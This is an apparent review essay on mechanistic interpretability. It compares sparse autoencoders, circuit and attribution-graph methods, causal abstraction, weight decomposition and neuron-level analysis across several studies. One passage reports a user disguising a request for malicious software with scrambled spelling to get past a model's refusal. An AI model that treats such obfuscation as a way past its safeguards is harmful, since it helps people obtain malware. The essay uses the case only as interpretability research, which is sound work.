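For inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the activation vectors are $(1,0,0)$, $(2,1,0)$ and $(3,2,1)$. The next layer reads only the direction $(1,2,2)$, but we couldn't identify it from the three vectors alone. In a small network we could find it by looking at the output weights. The post describes a more realistic layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in superposition, with ten neurons for each function. An SAE trained on that layer would find many directions that seem related to some task, but later layers would read few of them.

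One reader objected that we should be able to notice from the activations alone that the coloured shapes split into colour and shape. A reply in the post's discussion was that we can notice the split but still can't tell whether the network uses it. The two networks above show why this is correct. The same exchange includes a concession that the post's argument isn't conclusive. Another reader thought that in some of the cases, the SAE has found the right underlying features and only divided them up differently from the network. Such a difference would matter less for monitoring a network than for tracing its computation.

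The post suggests guessing the structure of the computation in advance, using information from several layers, or decomposing the weights directly. Most existing work uses information from several layers.

### Training a dictionary on the network's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed what the SAE has to preserve. They put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer's activation, run the rest of the network with its weights fixed, and compare the new output probabilities $\hat y$ with the original ones $y$. The loss is

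$$\text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where the KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The SAE no longer has to reconstruct anything that doesn't affect the output.

The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raise the model's prediction loss by similar amounts. The third is also trained to keep the activations of all later layers close to their original values.

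| What the SAE has to preserve | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs about twice as many active latents as the other two, which suggests that it uses many of them to represent structure with little effect on the output. Its directions are also more tightly clustered, so Braun and colleagues think it splits features more. Automated explanations of the latents were at least as good for the third SAE as for the ordinary one. The two new SAEs take 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

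Some of the second SAE's advantage could come from shortcuts, though, which are possible even in the adding network. An SAE with a single latent, pointing in the "circle" direction, could get every price right. For a red triangle, it would return a circle at a strength of 11/30, and the network would multiply this by 30 to get the correct price of 11, even though the red and triangle neurons would be inactive.

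Braun and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. When they inserted the output-trained SAE, the activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with the ordinary SAE, so the network was reaching similar outputs by a different path. This probably also explains why output-trained SAEs learned different features from different random seeds. When they also trained SAEs to preserve the later activations, those activations stayed almost as close to the originals as with the ordinary SAE, and separate runs found similar features.

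The extra requirement would rule out the circle shortcut, but not red-triangle latents in the adding network. A dictionary of nine combinations reconstructs every activation exactly, so it also preserves every later activation and output. That leaves the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the combinations, so training any of the three types of SAE would favour nine directions for a network that uses six. The Apollo post lists end-to-end SAEs among the promising methods but expresses doubt that any public technique, in its basic form, handles all the post's counterexamples.

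### Circuits built from latents

Another approach is to keep ordinary SAEs and find which of their latents the network needs for a particular behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for the small language model Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, then rewrote each activation as a sum of latents plus an error term for whatever the SAE missed. This left the model's output unchanged and let them treat each latent and error term as a node in the computation.

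One of their tasks was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. To measure how much a node $a$ matters, they compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The measure $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The node's indirect effect is

$$m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

the change in $m$ when the model processes the first prompt but $a$ takes the value it has on the second. There are too many nodes to test one at a time, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients and keep the nodes with the largest.

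They judge a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. Human raters also found the latents easier to interpret than the neurons.

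The comparison makes the latents look better than they are, because some of those nodes are error terms, which are whole vectors that can each carry far more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, performance dropped severely. The circuit they annotated by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. In this circuit, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry that information past the end of the relative clause. That is a sensible procedure, but most of the model's performance on the task depends on nodes outside the circuit.

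The latents clearly have some causal effect. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues took a classifier trained on data in which a person's gender perfectly predicted their profession. They switched off the latents in its circuit that a human judged to be irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

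This is good evidence that the chosen latents carried information about gender, but it doesn't show that they are the network's own units. SAEs trained on the activations had already fixed the list of candidates. If an SAE split the adding network's activations into nine combination latents, a circuit made of all nine would have a faithfulness of 1, and the only sign of a mistake would be the extra connections.

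### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build circuits from a cross-layer transcoder instead of SAEs. Transcoders approximate MLP layers. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The resulting replacement model uses these latents in place of the MLP neurons.

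A replacement for an 18-layer model, built with 10 million latents, predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The output now matches exactly, and the direct links between latents are linear. The link from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the strength

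$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of $s$ multiplied by a weight. The input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming links. The resulting attribution graph runs from the words of the prompt, through the active latents, to the predicted token.

One prompt gives the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and the model adds "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote a letter in the right position, and together they promote "DAG". The full graph can have millions of links, so the researchers prune it, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes. The pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

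### What the graphs leave unexplained

The errors appear in a graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph depends on them. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or words instead of errors, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that we can trace back to the words of the prompt.

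The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If errors supply 20% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length, but we can trace only $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the influence back to the prompt over two steps, and only 41% over four. In one example graph, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which gives longer paths, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

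Sometimes a circuit has too many error nodes for researchers to trace a behavior to its source. In one example, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell where the refusal came from.

The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. Given three options for the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B", for 1945. The graph shows that it answers "B" because an earlier latent marks B as the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on the attention patterns. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

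Even a complete graph depends on the units it starts from. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but each latent covered only some of the contexts. They often group such latents by hand, so part of the structure in a finished graph comes from the researchers.

Different transcoders can also give different accounts of the same computation. On a prompt that asks for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, the graph from the single-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with latents in the first layer. Its graph is much easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthen each other. If the original model has that loop, the simpler graph shows the wrong mechanism.

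Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder could reproduce every activation in its training data perfectly and still work differently from the model. They therefore test the graphs by changing latents and measuring the effects in the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. When they made the same changes in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer. This makes the graphs a reasonable guide to short stretches of computation, but much less reliable for long chains.

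### Causal abstraction

Several circuits could pass even a perfect test. To ask whether a network has only one correct explanation, we need a definition of a correct explanation, and the best-developed candidate is causal abstraction.

The idea is that an algorithm explains a network if the two respond in the same way to corresponding interventions. Let $\tau$ translate the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network $N$ into interventions on the algorithm $A$. Then for every intervention $I$ that we allow,

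$$\tau\big(N \text{ under } I\big) = A \text{ under } \omega(I).$$

We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and intervene on the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement doesn't tell us where the network stores each variable. A *constructive* abstraction adds that information by assigning each variable a separate group of the network's units. The definition also doesn't require an explanation to be simple. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself.

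Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements an algorithm. Suppose our algorithm for the coloured shapes looks up the prices of the colour and the shape and adds them. We run it on a red triangle but give its colour variable the value it has for a blue circle, so it outputs 13. Then we do the same to the network by copying the three colour coordinates from the blue circle's activation into the red triangle's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which the two outputs agree.

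Both networks above score 100%, because swapping colours always produces the activation of a real object. The score correctly indicates that the lookup network stores colour at this layer. But the lookup network never adds the price of a colour to the price of a shape, so the algorithm does not describe how the network gets its answer.

### Fitting almost any algorithm to a network

A network might not store a variable in particular neurons, so researchers usually allow a change of coordinates. They apply an invertible map $\phi$ to the activation, replace some of the new coordinates with their values from another input, apply $\phi^{-1}$, and run the rest of the network. Most studies restrict $\phi$ to rotations and reflections, in line with the linear representation hypothesis, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that.

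Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, in the sense that interchange interventions test, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are;
- every layer has a different activation for each input;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
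- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can do all of the algorithm's computation itself, as an enormous lookup table. Since each input has its own activation, the map can assign each activation the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, it can output an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

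This also happens with maps that a computer can learn. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had one internal variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, it perfectly fitted untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. It also fitted, less well, trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

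The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a researcher will find it. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one algorithm copied the first vector and did everything else in the last step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps having too little capacity. Still, a perfect score from a sufficiently flexible map is almost no evidence about the network, because a network with random weights can get one too.

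### Many circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of problem without flexible maps. They trained networks small enough to let them list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

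The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that made no errors. For each neuron in a circuit, they listed the logical operations that fitted its activations. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations.

They also worked in the reverse direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 different ways, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

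No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and groups of neurons rose from 8 to 3,700.

Some of these numbers make the problem look worse than it is. A circuit that works on its own may not be what the full network uses, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only in a connection that has little effect. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed causal tests on the full network.

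We also don't know how much of this carries over to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. Their networks for a single operation had plenty of spare capacity, and a language model may have much less. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers had only three neurons each, so this result doesn't settle the question.

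### Three accounts of modular addition

Even when researchers study one small network closely, a good explanation can turn out to be wrong about the units. A well-known example is a network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. It represents each number as an angle, using sines and cosines. To add two numbers $a$ and $b$, it needs

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b,$$

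where $\omega$ sets how far each step moves around the circle. The right-hand side contains products, but an MLP layer made of ReLUs has no operation for multiplying its inputs.

The original paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried every possible input and argued that multiplication described the layer's behaviour well. It didn't explain how the layer multiplied. One of the researchers later suggested that it used the identity

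$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

with the ReLUs approximating each square by a series of straight lines. Then *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* revised the account again, and concluded that the layer approximates an integral. We can see how this could work from

$$\int_0^{2\pi} \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta + \varphi)\big)\cos 2\varphi \; d\varphi = \tfrac23 \cos 2\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is $\omega(a+b)/2$, the result is proportional to the cosine the network needs. Each neuron supplies the function's value for one $\varphi$, and the output weights add these values.

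The revisions affect what we call a feature. In the second account, the layer's intermediate quantities are the squares of sums and differences. In the third, no part of the layer computes a square, and a single neuron is one sample point in a sum. This history shows that testing every input isn't enough to identify the units inside a layer. It doesn't show that all three accounts are equally good, since researchers replaced the second with the third because they looked at the neurons in more detail.

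### Restricting the maps and testing new interventions

One could reply to Sutter and colleagues that nobody should use such flexible maps, and their results give this some support. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, while the fit of the linear map rose roughly in line with the model's ability. They say that this might incline us towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have been doing part of the task.

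Allowing only linear maps assumes an answer to one of the questions we wanted to investigate. The small recurrent networks that store order by size would appear to have no variable for the middle token. Restricting the maps also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues used only groups of neurons and still found 159 matches.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a linear intervention can also mislead us about the mechanism. For example, suppose a layer contains two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and the network's answer is $r + 2q$, where $r$ comes from elsewhere. On normal inputs, $p$ and $r$ are both 1 or both −1, and $q$ is always 0. So $p$ matches the answer without affecting it, and $q$ would affect the answer only if something changed it from 0.

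If we take an input with $p = 1$ and replace its component along the direction $(1, 1)$ with that of an input with $p = -1$, the pair $(p, q)$ changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$, and the answer changes from 1 to −1. This intervention uses the correlation in $p$ to switch on a pathway through $q$ that is normally dormant, so the changed answer doesn't show that the network normally uses this direction. Méloux and colleagues describe a reply to this criticism, that such a direction still lets us predict and control the network. That is true and may be enough for some purposes, but it doesn't mean we have found the mechanism.

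A better reply is to require that an explanation correctly predict the results of interventions that nobody used to find it. In the example with $p$ and $q$, changing $p$ alone has no effect, which would reveal the mistake. Removing the shape distinguishes the adding network from the lookup network. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map had low accuracy on names that weren't in its training data, so this requirement also excludes many of the maps in their theorem. The requirement is close to the highest of the six levels of claim that Shi and colleagues distinguish.

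But many of the most informative interventions push the network into states that never occur naturally. The adding and lookup networks give the same answer for every real object, so their answers can differ only for something like a shapeless red thing. This matters partly because unusual inputs might produce such states. Even if they never occur, the difference between the networks matters to someone who wants to edit one of them, because changing the price of red means changing one output weight in the adding network and three in the lookup network.

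New interventions can rule out explanations, but more than one may remain. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. We could then prefer the simplest description, as the Apollo post suggests, but which one is simplest depends on how we measure simplicity. In the lookup network, each combination latent switches on exactly one neuron, so the combination latents seem to need only nine connections, compared with 18 for the property latents. However, the red-square latent also has a nonzero weight to the red-triangle neuron, whose bias cancels the effect. If we count such weights too, the combination latents have 45 connections, and the property latents become the simpler description, even though we built the network to look up combinations.

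## Weight components and neurons as the units

The adding and lookup networks have the same activations at the shared layer and differ only in their weights. We could tell them apart by reading those weights because there were so few. Some researchers want to do something similar with large networks, using the network's own parts as the units of explanation. One proposal is to split the weights into components. Another is to go back to individual neurons, which most of the field had given up on.

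### Splitting the weights

A network's weights form one long list of numbers, $\theta$, and we can write that list as a sum of other lists of the same length:

$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c.$$

Each $P_c$ is called a parameter component. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. It argues that a single component implements this fact, even if the weights involved are spread across many neurons and layers. Removing the component should make no difference on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

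There are endless ways to write a list as a sum, so their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), imposes three requirements, each with its own loss:

- **Faithfulness:** the components must add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta$ and $\sum_c P_c$.
- **Minimality:** the network should need few components on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for the current input, runs the network with only the top $k$, and penalises any change in the output.
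- **Simplicity:** each component should span few layers and have a low rank in each. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction.) The loss is $\sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} \lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}$, where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is active and 0 otherwise, the $\lambda$s are the singular values of its matrix in layer $l$, and $p$ is between 0 and 1.

They tested APD on the toy network that represents five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. Its weight matrix $W$ has five columns, one per feature. When only the third feature is active, only the third column matters, so the natural components are five matrices that each contain one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. APD found these components, and its learned columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones, although they were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition,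 a standard way to split a matrix, could not have found all five, because it returns at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

APD takes a lot of computation because every component is as large as the whole network. It also works only for a narrow range of settings, including $k$, which the researcher has to choose in advance.

### Removing components at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD with SPD, a method that needs less compute. SPD expresses each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, where $v_c$ is the direction a piece reads and $u_c$ is the direction it writes. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

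SPD also learns to predict a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, the causal importance of piece $c$ on input $x$. During training, it multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while a piece with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. If $W'$ is the resulting set of weights, the main terms of the loss are

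$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x \mid W'),\, f(x \mid W)\big) + \beta_3 \sum_c g_c(x)^p,$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The last term pushes the importances towards zero, so SPD has to find pieces that it can remove in almost any combination without changing the output. On the pentagon network, the pieces matched the true columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and were less than 1% too short.

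The coloured shapes show what this requirement adds. In the adding network, six neurons each read one property direction. An SAE would prefer nine combination latents, but nine combination pieces can't satisfy SPD. The activation vectors obey

$$x_{\text{red triangle}} = x_{\text{red square}} + x_{\text{blue triangle}} - x_{\text{blue square}},$$

and each piece is linear, so its contributions to the neurons' inputs obey the same equation. If we can remove a piece for the other three objects without changing those inputs, its contributions there are zero. Its contribution for a red triangle is then zero too, so it can't be the red-triangle piece. Six property pieces do work, and each object needs two of them.

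In the lookup network, each of nine neurons reads one combination of properties. We can again split the input weights by property, in which case each object needs two pieces. If we split them by neuron instead, each object needs only one. A red triangle needs only the red-triangle neuron's weights, because the other eight neurons output zero whether or not their input weights are present. Minimality therefore favours nine pieces here and six in the adding network, while any method that uses only activations must give the same answer for both.

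The same requirements don't always determine a single decomposition, though. The lookup network's output weights are a single row of nine prices. We can treat the row as one rank-one piece that every object needs, or as nine pieces that hold one price each, so that each object needs only one of the nine. Both versions are faithful, use one piece for any given object, and are as simple as rank-one pieces can be. We would need another rule to choose between them, such as a penalty on the total number of pieces.

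### Splitting and non-uniqueness in the weights

Parameter decomposition should be less prone to feature splitting. If a layer copies its input, a transcoder with more latents can always describe the copying in finer detail. Adding pieces to a parameter decomposition doesn't add detail in the same way, because the pieces still have to sum to the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by inserting an identity matrix, which copies its input, into the middle of the pentagon network. They allowed SPD 20 pieces for this matrix, and it used two, the smallest number that can sum to an identity matrix in two dimensions.

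The two directions could be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, or $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, since in both cases the two pieces $v_c v_c^\top$ sum to the identity matrix. Both pieces are important on almost every input, so the loss is the same for either pair. It is therefore sensible to treat the pair as a single component of rank two. This means SPD needs a further step to group pieces, and the right grouping is obvious only in toy models.

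In another toy model, the answer depends on the method. The model's 50 neurons compute 100 functions of the form $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$, so each neuron helps with several. APD and SPD both split the input weights into 100 components, one for each function. For the output weights, APD found 100 components, while SPD found 50 pieces that are active together, which its developers interpret as one component of rank 50. They think SPD's answer is correct and attribute APD's to a poorly chosen $k$. They may well be right, since SPD reconstructs the network's computations more cleanly. But they had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect, and when they set the importance penalty $\beta_3$ too high, SPD also split the output weights into roughly one piece for each function. The reconstruction got worse at that setting, a warning sign that researchers could also look for in a real network.

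### From toy models to language models

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the same group applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. As well as using random removals, their new version, VPD, searches for the partial removals of supposedly unimportant pieces that damage the output most, and trains the pieces so that the output holds up under those too. This is the kind of demanding test proposed in the previous section, because the interventions are chosen to break the decomposition.

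According to Shi and colleagues, VPD split about 28 million of the model's parameters into 38,912 rank-one pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues report that these pieces balanced sparsity and reconstruction better than transcoders did, with less feature splitting and comparable interpretability. The method also works on attention layers, where it found pieces that span several heads, including a pair that detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

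They write that pieces that meet all the requirements are strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one must first accept philosophically that networks other than toy models have such mechanisms.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, think the weights alone don't contain enough information. A weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and nothing in the matrix shows which inputs it will receive in practice. Their method, ASPD, therefore learns a dictionary for the activations and a decomposition of the weights together. Each activation latent switches one rank-one weight piece on or off. If $y$ is the matrix's true output, $\hat y$ the sum of the active pieces' outputs, and $R$ and $\hat R$ the activations and their reconstruction, the loss is

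$$\|y - \hat y\|^2 + \lambda\,\|R - \hat R\|^2,$$

with a fixed average number of latents active.

ASPD and VPD were compared on one matrix from each of three pretrained models. In the interpretability test, a language model was given four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. On Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, which is the rate expected from guessing. Pairs of VPD pieces also tended to be active on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. Adding a training signal at the matrix itself improved VPD's results, so VPD probably does poorly partly because it is trained mostly on the model's final output, which is far from a matrix in the middle of a deep network.

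But ASPD drops two of the older requirements. Its pieces need not sum to the weights, and its loss doesn't measure what happens when they are removed in other combinations. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements and found mixed or negative effects. But those requirements excluded combination pieces from the adding network. Without them, nine latents for combinations could each switch on a piece that produces the right output for its object, and one active piece per object would score better than two. ASPD can therefore reduce the ambiguity of the weights only by introducing the ambiguity of the SAE.

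We could avoid choosing components by treating each weight as a unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that this is feasible in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, where a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually. In ordinary transformers, the fraction is close to zero. Individual weights in the layers that read from or write to the residual stream also depend on its coordinate system, which we can rotate without changing what the model does.

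### The case against neurons

Neurons have fixed coordinates because the activation function acts on each one separately. Using them as units also requires no extra training. Researchers abandoned them because they were hard to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

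Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, add two more objections from the earlier literature. A model seems to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, so we might not be able to relate neurons across layers. And some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to be spread over many neurons.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-or-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. We can calculate the losses if the model has only this neuron to predict the next token.

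If the neuron fires in just one context, the model predicts perfectly when it is on. When it is off, which happens three-quarters of the time, three tokens are equally likely, and the loss is $\ln 3$. The average loss is

$$\tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires in two contexts, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, compared with $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ without the neuron. The neuron reduces the loss most when it is on half the time, because its state then carries the most information. This reduction is the same whether or not the two contexts have anything in common.

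This differs from superposition because the two contexts produce exactly the same activation, so neither an SAE at this layer nor anything later in the network could separate them. The effect depends on neurons being scarce. Two neurons that each fire in two contexts can identify all four contexts and reduce the loss to almost zero, while two neurons that each fire in one context leave a loss of $\tfrac12 \ln 2 \approx 0.35$. Three neurons can identify all four with one context each.

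Neurons can also appear polysemantic for other reasons. Cui and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose incidentally from noise or from a penalty that encourages sparsity. Many neurons fire for both a river bank and a bank that lends money, and standard measures count this as two concepts sharing a neuron. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that most such neurons respond to the word itself, whatever it means.

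### The essay that reopened the question

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata had helped write "Zoom In", the paper that introduced the neuron for cats and cars. "Zoom In" also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons read out a feature spread in this way.

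Cammarata attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1, the image classifier that paper studied, to its architecture and to weak tools. With standard improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata also trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind, but they did not pack unrelated things together.

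For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Much of the apparent polysemanticity seemed to have grown from a single starting point. One neuron began by detecting the letter sequence "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence.

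The InceptionV1 result is the strongest part of this evidence because it changes the architecture and keeps the rest fixed. It would be hard to explain if late neurons had to be polysemantic for lack of room. The percentages are less certain. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". The second choice brings back the circularity in the definition of a feature. A rater who knows how the "do it yourself" neuron developed will call its functions related, but someone who sees only the finished neuron may not. Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also means that it counts as two clean units even if the poles are unrelated.

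### How sparse and how predictable

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers asked whether the model depends on few neurons at a time, whether each neuron has few roles, and whether a short description can predict what the neuron does.

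To test the first, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, which raised its loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

For the second, they traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". They therefore judged a neuron by its role in the computation rather than by whether the texts that activate it look alike. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were still polysemantic.

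For the third, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's activity token by token. Substituting these estimates for a switched-off neuron's activity undid 73% of the recoverable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active. Texts written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

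This last test is impressive because the agents had to know what activates the neuron to beat 10 billion tokens of real text. The 95% figure is less impressive because overly broad descriptions can score well when the comparison is with random text, as with the Arabic latent.

Other studies support the same conclusion. Arora and colleagues, who found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE latents, could control subject–verb agreement with a circuit of about 100 neurons, far fewer than Marks and colleagues had needed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder latents each closely match a single neuron, reading and writing nearly the same directions and being active when the neuron is. The remaining latents differ from one training seed to the next. This suggests why separate runs agree only in part. At least for transcoders, much of what they agree on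 may be the model's original neurons. The remaining latents still represent many interpretable concepts, though, so we can't dismiss them as noise.

### What neurons write

A neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector to the residual stream, so we can ask what that vector means as well as what makes the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic, examined both and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

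One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it contributes the token "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the number of neurons involved didn't make the computation unreadable.

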